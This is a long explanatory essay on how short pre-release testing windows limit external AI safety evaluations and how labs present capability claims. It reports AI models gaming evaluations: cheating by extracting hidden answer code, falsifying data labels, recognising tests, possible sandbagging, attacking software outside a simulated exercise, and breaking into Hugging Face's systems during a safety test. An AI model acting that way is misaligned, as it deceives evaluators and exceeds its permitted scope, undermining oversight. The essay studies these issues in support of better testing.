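The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats "at least 20 business days" of testing time as appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for external evaluations, also describes 20 business days as often necessary for substantially new systems. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 testing windows predate it, so the labs broke no promise by allowing less time.

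The standard of twenty business days is four weeks. A seven-day window contains five business days, a quarter of the standard, and UK AISI had less than a sixth of the standard with Opus 4.6. No window in the table clearly reaches four weeks, although the longest ones that Google DeepMind and xAI reported may, so the standard seems demanding but not impossible.

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August. It delivered preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to respond. For o1-preview, METR's evaluation ended three days before the launch. A check made before publication does little good if the publisher has no time to change anything, so a full measure of the window would include the time a lab has to investigate a bad result, fix the model and test it again.

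The Code also lets a signatory go without external evaluators if it has already shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. A minor update may need less testing than a new generation of model, but that is a poor reason for testing GPT-6 Astra for three days, since OpenAI called it the most capable model it had ever broadly released. Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

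### What an evaluator can do in one week and in three

An evaluator with a week mostly runs existing tests. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed published evaluations and other research on access. They conclude that evaluators with one to three weeks can try simple prompts, use public benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, build software tailored to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. This conclusion is informed judgement, since they did not run an experiment in which similar teams tested the same model for different lengths of time, but it fits what evaluators have reported.

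Installing the tests, fixing faults and interpreting results all use part of the testing window. For example, US CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, and the system card mentioned only that this work included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or defeat its safeguards.

Three weeks can be enough time to check whether test results are trustworthy. During its GPT-5 evaluation, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review made deliberate underperformance seem unlikely and also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions for METR about whether anything could make the results misleading. Without such checks, a dangerous model that hides its abilities would get a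 reassuring score.

Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluator running out of time. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it "decided to not provide any formal assessment".

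Apollo declined to publish a conclusion it could not support, as a journalism of verification requires. The *Los Angeles Times* made a similar decision when it left out the unverified story of the blue dress. But Apollo's decision did not delay the launch. The newspaper controlled what appeared in its own pages, while an external evaluator can withhold only its own verdict and cannot stop the lab from publishing.

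Seven months later, Apollo did report results for GPT-6 Astra after three days of testing. For two of those days, it had fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That looks like a large improvement, and judging by the number of runs, three days seems to be enough time to collect plenty of data.

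At its highest reasoning-effort setting, Astra said in about half of Apollo's samples that it was probably being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, meaning whether it would act as its developers intended. Apollo would have needed tests that Astra could not recognise, which take time to invent, rather than more runs of the same test.

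In UK AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell whether it would also attack real targets. OpenAI published its system card while the institute was still running experiments to find out.

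Short testing periods can therefore produce false alarms as well as false reassurance. Charnock and colleagues expect longer access to reduce both. False reassurance may be the more common error, because an evaluator who runs out of time before finding a problem has nothing alarming to report. Readers may then take the lack of reported problems as a sign that the model is safe, which favours the lab even if no one intended to mislead them.

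### When better access still gives no clear answer

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, suggests that access alone is not enough to fix the problems with safety testing. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, another version with some restrictions removed, and the model's raw reasoning. It also answered questions about its internal practices and told METR about incidents inside the company.

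METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tests can measure reliably. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

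METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing, supplied those scores.

More days with the same tasks would not have settled how to count an attempt that broke the rules. More time might have helped METR write tasks that are harder to cheat on, but that work has to begin long before a particular model arrives. Labs could delay a release to allow enough time for the available tests, but if those tests are too weak, waiting won't fix them without better methods.

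### Why windows are short

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators were getting far less time to test models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single, usage-limited connection to the model, so they could not run large tests in the time available. Larger tests also cost more to run. An evaluator with the same number of days as a year earlier might therefore get less done.

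Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the deeper problem behind short testing windows is that labs grant access voluntarily and evaluators need to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, windows may be short both because labs are in a hurry and because evaluators cannot insist on more time.

OpenAI's management has confirmed that the pace has increased. In a July 2026 memo announcing that safety teams would report to a head of research and safety, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the company was training models much faster. He wrote, "Release cycles have come down greatly in turn" (quoted in aidatumpoint, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*). Chen's statement is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because he is a senior manager who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

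However, the memo's wording leaves the role of competition open. Chen attributed shorter release cycles to faster training, and a lab without rivals might also release more often if it could build models more quickly. A shorter cycle also doesn't have to mean a shorter testing window. A lab could launch a model every two months and still let evaluators test each one for four weeks while its researchers trained the next. It would have to keep each finished model off the market for those weeks, and competition probably matters most in whether a lab is willing to do that.

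According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen argued that the new structure would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Their earlier involvement could make up for shorter testing time by catching problems sooner. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation would have less power to delay a product.

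David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his charge that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believed was needed. He wanted safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

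According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson described his colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices". His account therefore supports haste as an explanation more than it supports deliberate self-interest, at least for the people who do the testing. Few people were better placed to see how OpenAI prepared its safety reports, though someone who resigns in protest is likely to describe the worst of a workplace.

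An OpenAI spokesperson answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had shelved a launch that week after a model failed its safety tests, so a failed test can still stop a release. The company also said it was working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use.

All this evidence about cause is testimony, mostly about one company. Nobody quoted here had a comparison group like the publicly funded consortia that Hill and Stein used. The sources agree that OpenAI has sped up and that some testers have too little time, but how much of this comes from fear of rivals remains a matter of informed opinion.

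### What might make up for lost days

OpenAI's main defence is that a day of testing now achieves more than it used to. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time (about 80 years on a single chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get around a model's safeguards. The search continued while a limited group of customers previewed the model.

Automation suits this problem because a program can easily generate attacks and recognise many of the successful ones. It is less useful when researchers do not yet know what failure they are looking for. Also in July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that when staff began using a model trained to work on long tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added closer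 monitoring before restoring limited use.

OpenAI took this as support for its policy of "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems gradually and improves safeguards as problems emerge. Robinson regards the same policy as trial and error that has become too dangerous. Their disagreement depends largely on how much harm a model could do before anyone noticed and fixed the fault. A limited release can be a good substitute for more testing if early failures are minor, but if one failure could be catastrophic, the testing has to be finished before release, however long it takes.

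Labs can also give evaluators more time by sharing an unfinished version of the model, called a checkpoint. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, and gave GPT-5's evaluators both early checkpoints and candidates for the final version. But the model may change before release. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the *Financial Times* that it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models.

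Whether that reply is good enough depends on what changed after the test. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so a lab that gives evaluators the full period may have to either let them test an early version or delay the launch. The lab could reduce this problem by letting evaluators develop their tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, external evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that its staff could try to reproduce them on both early snapshots and the final version. This saved time but left the final check to Anthropic.

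Labs can also fit more testing into the same number of days by using more people. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5, and one of them, Microsoft's red team, used more than 70 experts. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so its team was not fully independent. Still, several teams working for three weeks can cover far more than one team can, so the length of the testing period alone doesn't measure how much testing was done.

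Adding teams does not always make up for a lack of time, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. A team that discovers on its last day that the model recognises its tests has no time to write better ones. The GPT-6 Astra card shows the same pattern as Hill and Stein's survey of hurried scientists. The card includes findings from at least five outside organisations, which makes the testing look broad, but Apollo and UK AISI both warned that limited time had weakened their conclusions.

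OpenAI also released Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A gradual release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. A few days is too short for evaluators to do much of the work they had no time for earlier, but it may be enough to stop a fault that early users notice at once.

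### Whether release is still the moment that matters

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks the debate wrongly focuses on the release date. In a post quoted by Axios, he argued that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable but badly aligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. He had a recent example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models, acting on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More time before release would not have prevented this, because it happened during one of OpenAI's safety tests.

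Hobbhahn thinks external evaluators should start work during training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, while xAI said its outside tests of Grok 4 finished before that stage. By Hobbhahn's standard, OpenAI's three-week testing window came late, though it was longer than most in the table. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring alignment tests before staff could use its Astra models and restricting access at first.

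In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect. If a later model seemed to behave much better, METR would want to know whether it had really improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that a traditional evaluation before release could not answer this question, because evaluators would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

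Hobbhahn is probably right about where some of the danger lies, but the launch date still matters for the comparison with journalism because that is usually when a lab publishes its safety claims and customers begin to rely on them. Testing during training could give evaluators months to develop their methods and follow up odd results, so they would have more to report at launch. Labs would have to give evaluators access much earlier and would sometimes have to delay a launch to let them finish an experiment.

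## How labs announce capabilities

A lab can publish a capability claim long before outsiders can try the model. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at a mathematics contest for models the public could not yet use. A lab may fail at verification by publishing a result before anyone has properly checked it, or at proportion by giving a sound result more prominence than it deserves.

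### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, who write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points. In 2025, for the first time, the organisers invited AI companies to try the same problems.

Students at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) received their medals on Saturday 19 July. At about 6 p.m. local time, or 1 a.m. in California, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. One of the contest's graders wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that the students had held their medals for less than an hour by then. At dinner that evening, employees of another AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions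 on the spot. A coordinator, one of the officials who settle the marks, described similar requests in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* and presumed that the companies wanted to publish quickly.

Google DeepMind waited until Monday, 21 July, to publish its announcement. Kunvar Thaman (2025) posted a link to it on a mathematics forum at 17:02 that day, in *gdm claims gold medal*. If the forum's timestamps are in UTC, the link went up 57 hours after Wei's post.

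OpenAI and Google both reported 35 points on the same five IMO problems, but different people graded their solutions. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. Writing for Google, Luong and Lockhart (2025) explained in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the same criteria they used for students.

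OpenAI's graders had the evidence and skill to detect a false claim. Their independence is less certain because OpenAI had recruited them. But OpenAI posted the proofs online, so any mathematician could mark them again. The research group Epoch AI examined both labs' solutions, and its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the models had solved the five problems "without a single logical gap". Official marking would probably have given OpenAI the same score.

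The official check was also narrower than the word "officially" in Google's title suggests. Luong and Lockhart noted that the IMO had confirmed the answers but had not validated the system, the process or the underlying model. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, praised the solutions in Google's announcement. In a separate statement, which The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) quotes, he wrote that the IMO "cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used". It also could not tell whether humans had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. By waiting, Google got independent marks for its answers, but readers still had to trust its account of how the model had produced them, as they did with OpenAI's.

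The labs also disagreed about whether OpenAI had broken an embargo. Simon Willison (2025) collected their statements. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO's board had originally asked all AI labs to publish "only after the official results had been verified by independent experts" and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," Brown wrote.

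Others made harsher accusations. The forum post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* repeated a friend's report that the IMO had asked companies to wait a week and that OpenAI had announced before the closing ceremony. The claim about the ceremony looks wrong, since the grader who complained about OpenAI's timing said the announcement came after the medals. The post also quoted a coordinator's impression that the jury and coordinators found OpenAI's behaviour "rude and inappropriate".

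Both labs' accounts can be true. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a version of the contest that used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI declined, and Brown said nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language. OpenAI may therefore never have heard what the organisers asked of the labs that took part. On this evidence, OpenAI honoured the request it received, though it could have asked whether there were others.

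The embargo had as much to do with courtesy to the students as with accuracy, but OpenAI's timing did affect checking at other companies. The grader wrote that competing companies rushed to announce their own results afterwards. They were in the position of Kovach and Rosenstiel's CNN editor, and the requests for marking at dinner show how little checking some of them would have accepted. Google had already lost the chance to be first, so waiting two more days did it little harm. Hassabis then used the delay to promote Google's result, calling it the first official gold-level grading for an AI system. Pant and Trombetta's model predicts this reward for a careful publisher that comes second.

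Proportion was a bigger problem than accuracy. Wei called the result "a longstanding grand challenge in AI". Epoch AI compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose ratings mostly fall between 5 and 50. The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. The new models therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability on the 2025 problems. Epoch AI did credit them with a real gain in reliability, because they produced five complete proofs with one submission each.

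Readers also saw only the results that companies chose to announce. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that several companies had "quietly tested new models", and any that did badly could stay silent. Two or three good results mean less if nobody knows how many companies tried. Students can't withhold their results, because the IMO publishes their marks even when they score zero.

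### Old solutions announced as new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, the vice-president in charge of OpenAI's science programme, announced a result that had been checked even less than the Olympiad proofs. He wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, left a large collection of difficult problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which remain open.

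Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems. Bloom's site listed the problems as open only because he did not know about those papers.

The error arose when one person restated another's claim. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke first wrote, accurately, that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". The Decoder noted that other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim, which may have looked like confirmation.

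Weil had deleted the post by 20 October, within days of writing it. Rivals helped to publicise the mistake. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* quotes Hassabis, who called it "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who joked at OpenAI's expense. The correction came much faster than the three years that structural biologists typically took to improve on a rushed protein structure, because Bloom, the person best able to spot the error, ran the list that Weil was citing. OpenAI could have avoided the error by sending Bloom one message before publishing.

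The mistake flattered OpenAI, but it was probably due to haste rather than deceit, since an executive who wanted to mislead people would be unlikely to choose a claim that Bloom could refute immediately. The true story was also worth telling, because finding solutions that a specialist has missed is useful to mathematicians, but it would have made a weaker headline. Famous problems and gold medals attract attention much as the blockbuster stories in *Warp Speed* did, so a lab has a reason to describe its results in those terms.

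### Which scores appear in an announcement

Few capability claims involve a famous problem. Most are benchmark scores in a launch post, and the lab decides which scores to include. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the decisions made throughout 2025 by 11 developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

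These developers made 139 releases during the year. Baack and colleagues read the main announcement of each and noted by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They treated minor variants of a benchmark as one, and in their analysis counted different sizes of a model as one release. They found at least one benchmark for 112 of the 139 releases, and 231 different benchmarks in all.

Of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements analysed, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics contest, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. A reader comparing new models from two developers may therefore find few scores that both have published.

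Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. To compare their descriptions, Baack and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, using eight broad groups with 22 narrower categories. LiveCodeBench, for example, is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

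Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A lab may have to write a new test because the old ones have become too easy for its models. But it knows its model's strengths when it decides what to test, and rivals may never publish a score for comparison.

Criticism of a benchmark did little to discourage its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report. Developers may have kept using it so that readers could compare new models with old ones, but faulty questions make those comparisons less reliable than they appear.

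None of the 231 benchmarks measured bias, potential harms or resistance to attack. Labs usually put those results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues excluded because they wanted to know how developers advertise to the general public. A score missing from an announcement may therefore appear in the system card. But someone who reads only the announcement will see many measurements of what a model can do without any of its risks.

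The study also covers only one year, so it cannot show that labs have become more selective. One researcher assigned the categories and the other two reviewed them, whereas the researchers who coded the Lewinsky coverage worked independently in pairs. This weakens the findings about labels more than the counts of where each benchmark appeared.

The two main percentages also make announcements look more fragmented than they are. They count each benchmark once, however often it appears, so a test that one developer mentioned once counts as much as AIME 2025. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests from models that write text, so some of the variety is unavoidable.

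Baack and colleagues also could not see the scores that developers left out, so their figures show that labs have plenty of room to select favourable results but not how often they do it. Lawrence Chan had the same difficulty in his July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to announce Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but could not tell from the post.

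Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are now "marketing tools as much as they serve a scientific process". Chan answers the question in the essay's title with "Of course not", but writes that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct". These views are compatible because launch posts are advertising, and advertisements can mislead with accurate figures.

### How true scores can mislead

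In an invented example, a lab tests its new model and a rival's on four benchmarks, giving both the same instructions and one attempt at each question. The new model scores 60% on coding, 70% on mathematics, 66% on science and 50% on office work. The rival scores 62%, 74%, 65% and 57%, so its average is three points higher. The lab can turn this deficit into a 16-point lead by making four choices.

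| What the lab reports | New model | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four benchmarks | 61.5% | 64.5% | −3 |
| Science only | 66% | 65% | +1 |
| Science, against the rival's older version | 66% | 61% | +5 |
| The same, with better instructions for the new model | 68% | 61% | +7 |
| The same, counting success in any of four attempts | 77% | 61% | +16 |

The first choice is the benchmark. The lab leads with science because that is the only test on which its model is ahead.

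A lab may also compare its new model with scores that a rival published a year earlier, even if the rival has since improved its model. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it used OpenAI's figures for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Chan found that a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan did not think Anthropic had acted unreasonably, because developers update their models often and don't always publish new scores. Chan also judged Claude 3 slightly better in practice, so the poor comparison may have led readers to the right conclusion.

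The third choice is the test set-up. A lab can raise a score by asking the model to reason step by step, showing it worked examples, or giving it tools. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when prompted to reason in steps. It scored 87.2% with the method used for the competing models. OpenAI disclosed the prompting in its caption but did not say there that the other models were tested without it.

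The number of attempts makes the largest difference in the example. Suppose the new model always answers 60% of the science questions correctly, never answers another 20% correctly, and has a 40% chance of answering each of the rest correctly on any attempt. With one attempt at each question, it scores 60 + (20 × 0.4) = 68%. With four attempts, its chance of failing every time on one of the uncertain questions is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so it gets about 87% of them right at least once. The same model then scores 60 + (20 × 0.87) ≈ 77%.

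Whether it is fair to count a success within several attempts depends on the task. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, so this is a sensible measure of hacking ability. It is less suitable for medical advice, because the person asking can't pick out the one correct answer from four.

Even on hacking tests, labs differ in how many attempts they give a model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts on one set of exercises and within 16 on another, and Anthropic allowed eight on one of its own tests. Models got one attempt on most of the other tests in the review.

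If the lab's footnotes disclosed all four choices, every statement in its announcement would be true. A customer who looked only at the chart would still pick the worse model for three of the four kinds of work.

Real differences in one model's results can be even larger, depending on who runs the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reported that MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests, gave Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro 13 of 42 points on the 2025 Olympiad problems, which is short of bronze. The model got that score even though MathArena let it choose among 32 attempts at each answer. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, then got gold-level results from the same model without further training, by organising its work differently. Some of his prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion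 to proceed by induction.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some AI systems write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, which can give readers much better evidence. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 used such languages to solve four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart recalled that experts first had to translate the problems and that the computation took two to three days.

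In 2025 the AI company Harmonic also used a model that writes formal proofs. According to Epoch AI, the model solved the same five Olympiad problems as the models from OpenAI and Google.

A formal proof is a theorem and every step of its argument, written in a language like Lean. A small program checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if one does not. If the lab publishes the proof, readers can run the program themselves, so they don't have to trust the lab or follow the argument. They still have to check that the formal theorem means what the lab announced, but that usually takes far less work than checking the proof by hand.

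The trade-off between speed and accuracy almost disappears under these conditions. In the illustrative model of a race to publish, a publisher should not check at all if its rival takes ten days on average and the loss from an error equals the gain from being first. Its chance of error is then 40%. If checking removed errors a hundred times faster, the same publisher should check for about five hours, which would cut the chance of error to about 0.5%. A lab with a fast and reliable check can therefore be careful even in a close race.

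Labs can therefore announce results quickly and still verify them. But a formal check requires somebody to put the problem into a formal language first, and OpenAI declined the Lean version of the 2025 contest because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. A formal check would not have prevented the Erdős mistake either, because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether somebody published the same result years ago. It also doesn't measure how difficult or important a theorem is. Epoch AI pointed out that none of the five problems Harmonic's model solved was as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof had solved a year earlier.

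A correct theorem is also only indirect evidence about the model that found it. Readers depend on the lab to tell them how many problems the model attempted, how much computing power it used and how much the lab's researchers helped.

### Claims about hacking

Practical skills are harder to demonstrate than theorems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Calling a product dangerous also advertises its power, and most sceptics could not test the model.

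Anthropic had claimed a "leap" in both finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and assessed each skill separately.

Outside tests supported the claim about exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

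Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that this was because some of the tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. These choices of version and benchmark hid Mythos Preview's real lead, though similar choices can also make a model seem ahead when it isn't.

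The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record across 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so they would probably have found many more even with an older model. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, had already examined it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools.

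Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which would still save human experts a lot of time. The announcement was therefore right about one skill and perhaps overstated the other, and Anthropic gave both equal prominence.

Anthropic made its claim before much of this evidence existed. Two of the benchmarks that best separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 came out after the announcement. As with ABC's report of the blue dress, later confirmation does not show how well the publisher had checked the claim before publishing it. But Anthropic had run its own tests, and it let outside organisations use the model and report what they found, including disappointing results like curl's.

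### What outsiders can check quickly

Outsiders can check a claim fastest when the lab publishes something they can test without the model. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, and running an attack on software shows whether it works. The written Olympiad proofs needed skilled readers, who could start checking as soon as the labs posted the proofs. Checking a claim to have solved an open problem also requires someone who knows the literature.

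Benchmark scores are quick to check only if outsiders can use the model and know how the lab ran the test. The 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai was better than the 2025 one in both respects. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit, and the organisers graded the answers. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four leading models and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this with its 2025 model because it wasn't available to the public.

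Claims about usefulness take longer to check. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI still could not tell how many more software flaws it would find than an older model on the same budget. To find out, someone would have to run both models on the same software with the same budget, then have experts sort the real flaws from the false alarms. This would cost far more than rerunning a benchmark, and only organisations with access to the model could do it.

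Claims about how a lab obtained a result are the hardest to check, because the result may not show how it was produced. OpenAI said that its Olympiad model was a general-purpose system that it had not optimised for the contest. Mathematicians could confirm all five proofs without learning whether this was true. The claim mattered more than the medal, since methods that work only on contest problems would do little for OpenAI's other products.

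## Whether safety reports support their conclusions

A long safety report does not necessarily give readers the reasoning that leads from a test result to "safe enough". Still, a loss of depth seems to be the charge that fits labs least. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), whereas a cable bulletin lasts a few minutes. System cards are also long and technical.

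### The steps of a safety argument

A complete argument has seven steps. The table gives an invented example about biological weapons.

| Step | What the lab has to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who could use the model to do what harm | Someone with a biology degree but no specialist training makes a known virus |
| Threshold | How much ability would make the threat serious | The model raises the share of such people who complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points |
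| Test | How the lab measures that ability | 80 volunteers try a harmless version of the work, half of them with the model |
| Elicitation | What testers did to draw out the model's full ability | They switch off the model's refusals and allow unlimited questions |
| Result | What happened, with a margin of error | 3 of 40 succeed with the model and 2 of 40 without it |
| Safeguard | What prevents misuse, and how well it works | None, because the result is below the threshold |
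| Conclusion | Why the other steps make the model safe enough | The model adds little to what people can already do |

In this example, the model raised the success rate by only 2.5 points, but with so few volunteers the margin of error is roughly 11 points either way. The true effect could therefore be as high as 13 points, which is over the threshold. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would be about 5 points, and the lab could rule out an effect of 10 points. A lab that published only the 2.5-point difference would be telling the truth, and its model might well be safe, but readers would have no good reason to believe that the model was safe.

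A lab can also argue that its model can do harm but that safeguards will prevent it. The evidence then has to be about the safeguards, such as how often they miss a dangerous request and whether they were running the whole time. Labs have had to rely more on this kind of argument as their models have improved.

### What labs left out in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published many test results, which often looked strong, but they mostly did not explain why those results meant a model was safe.

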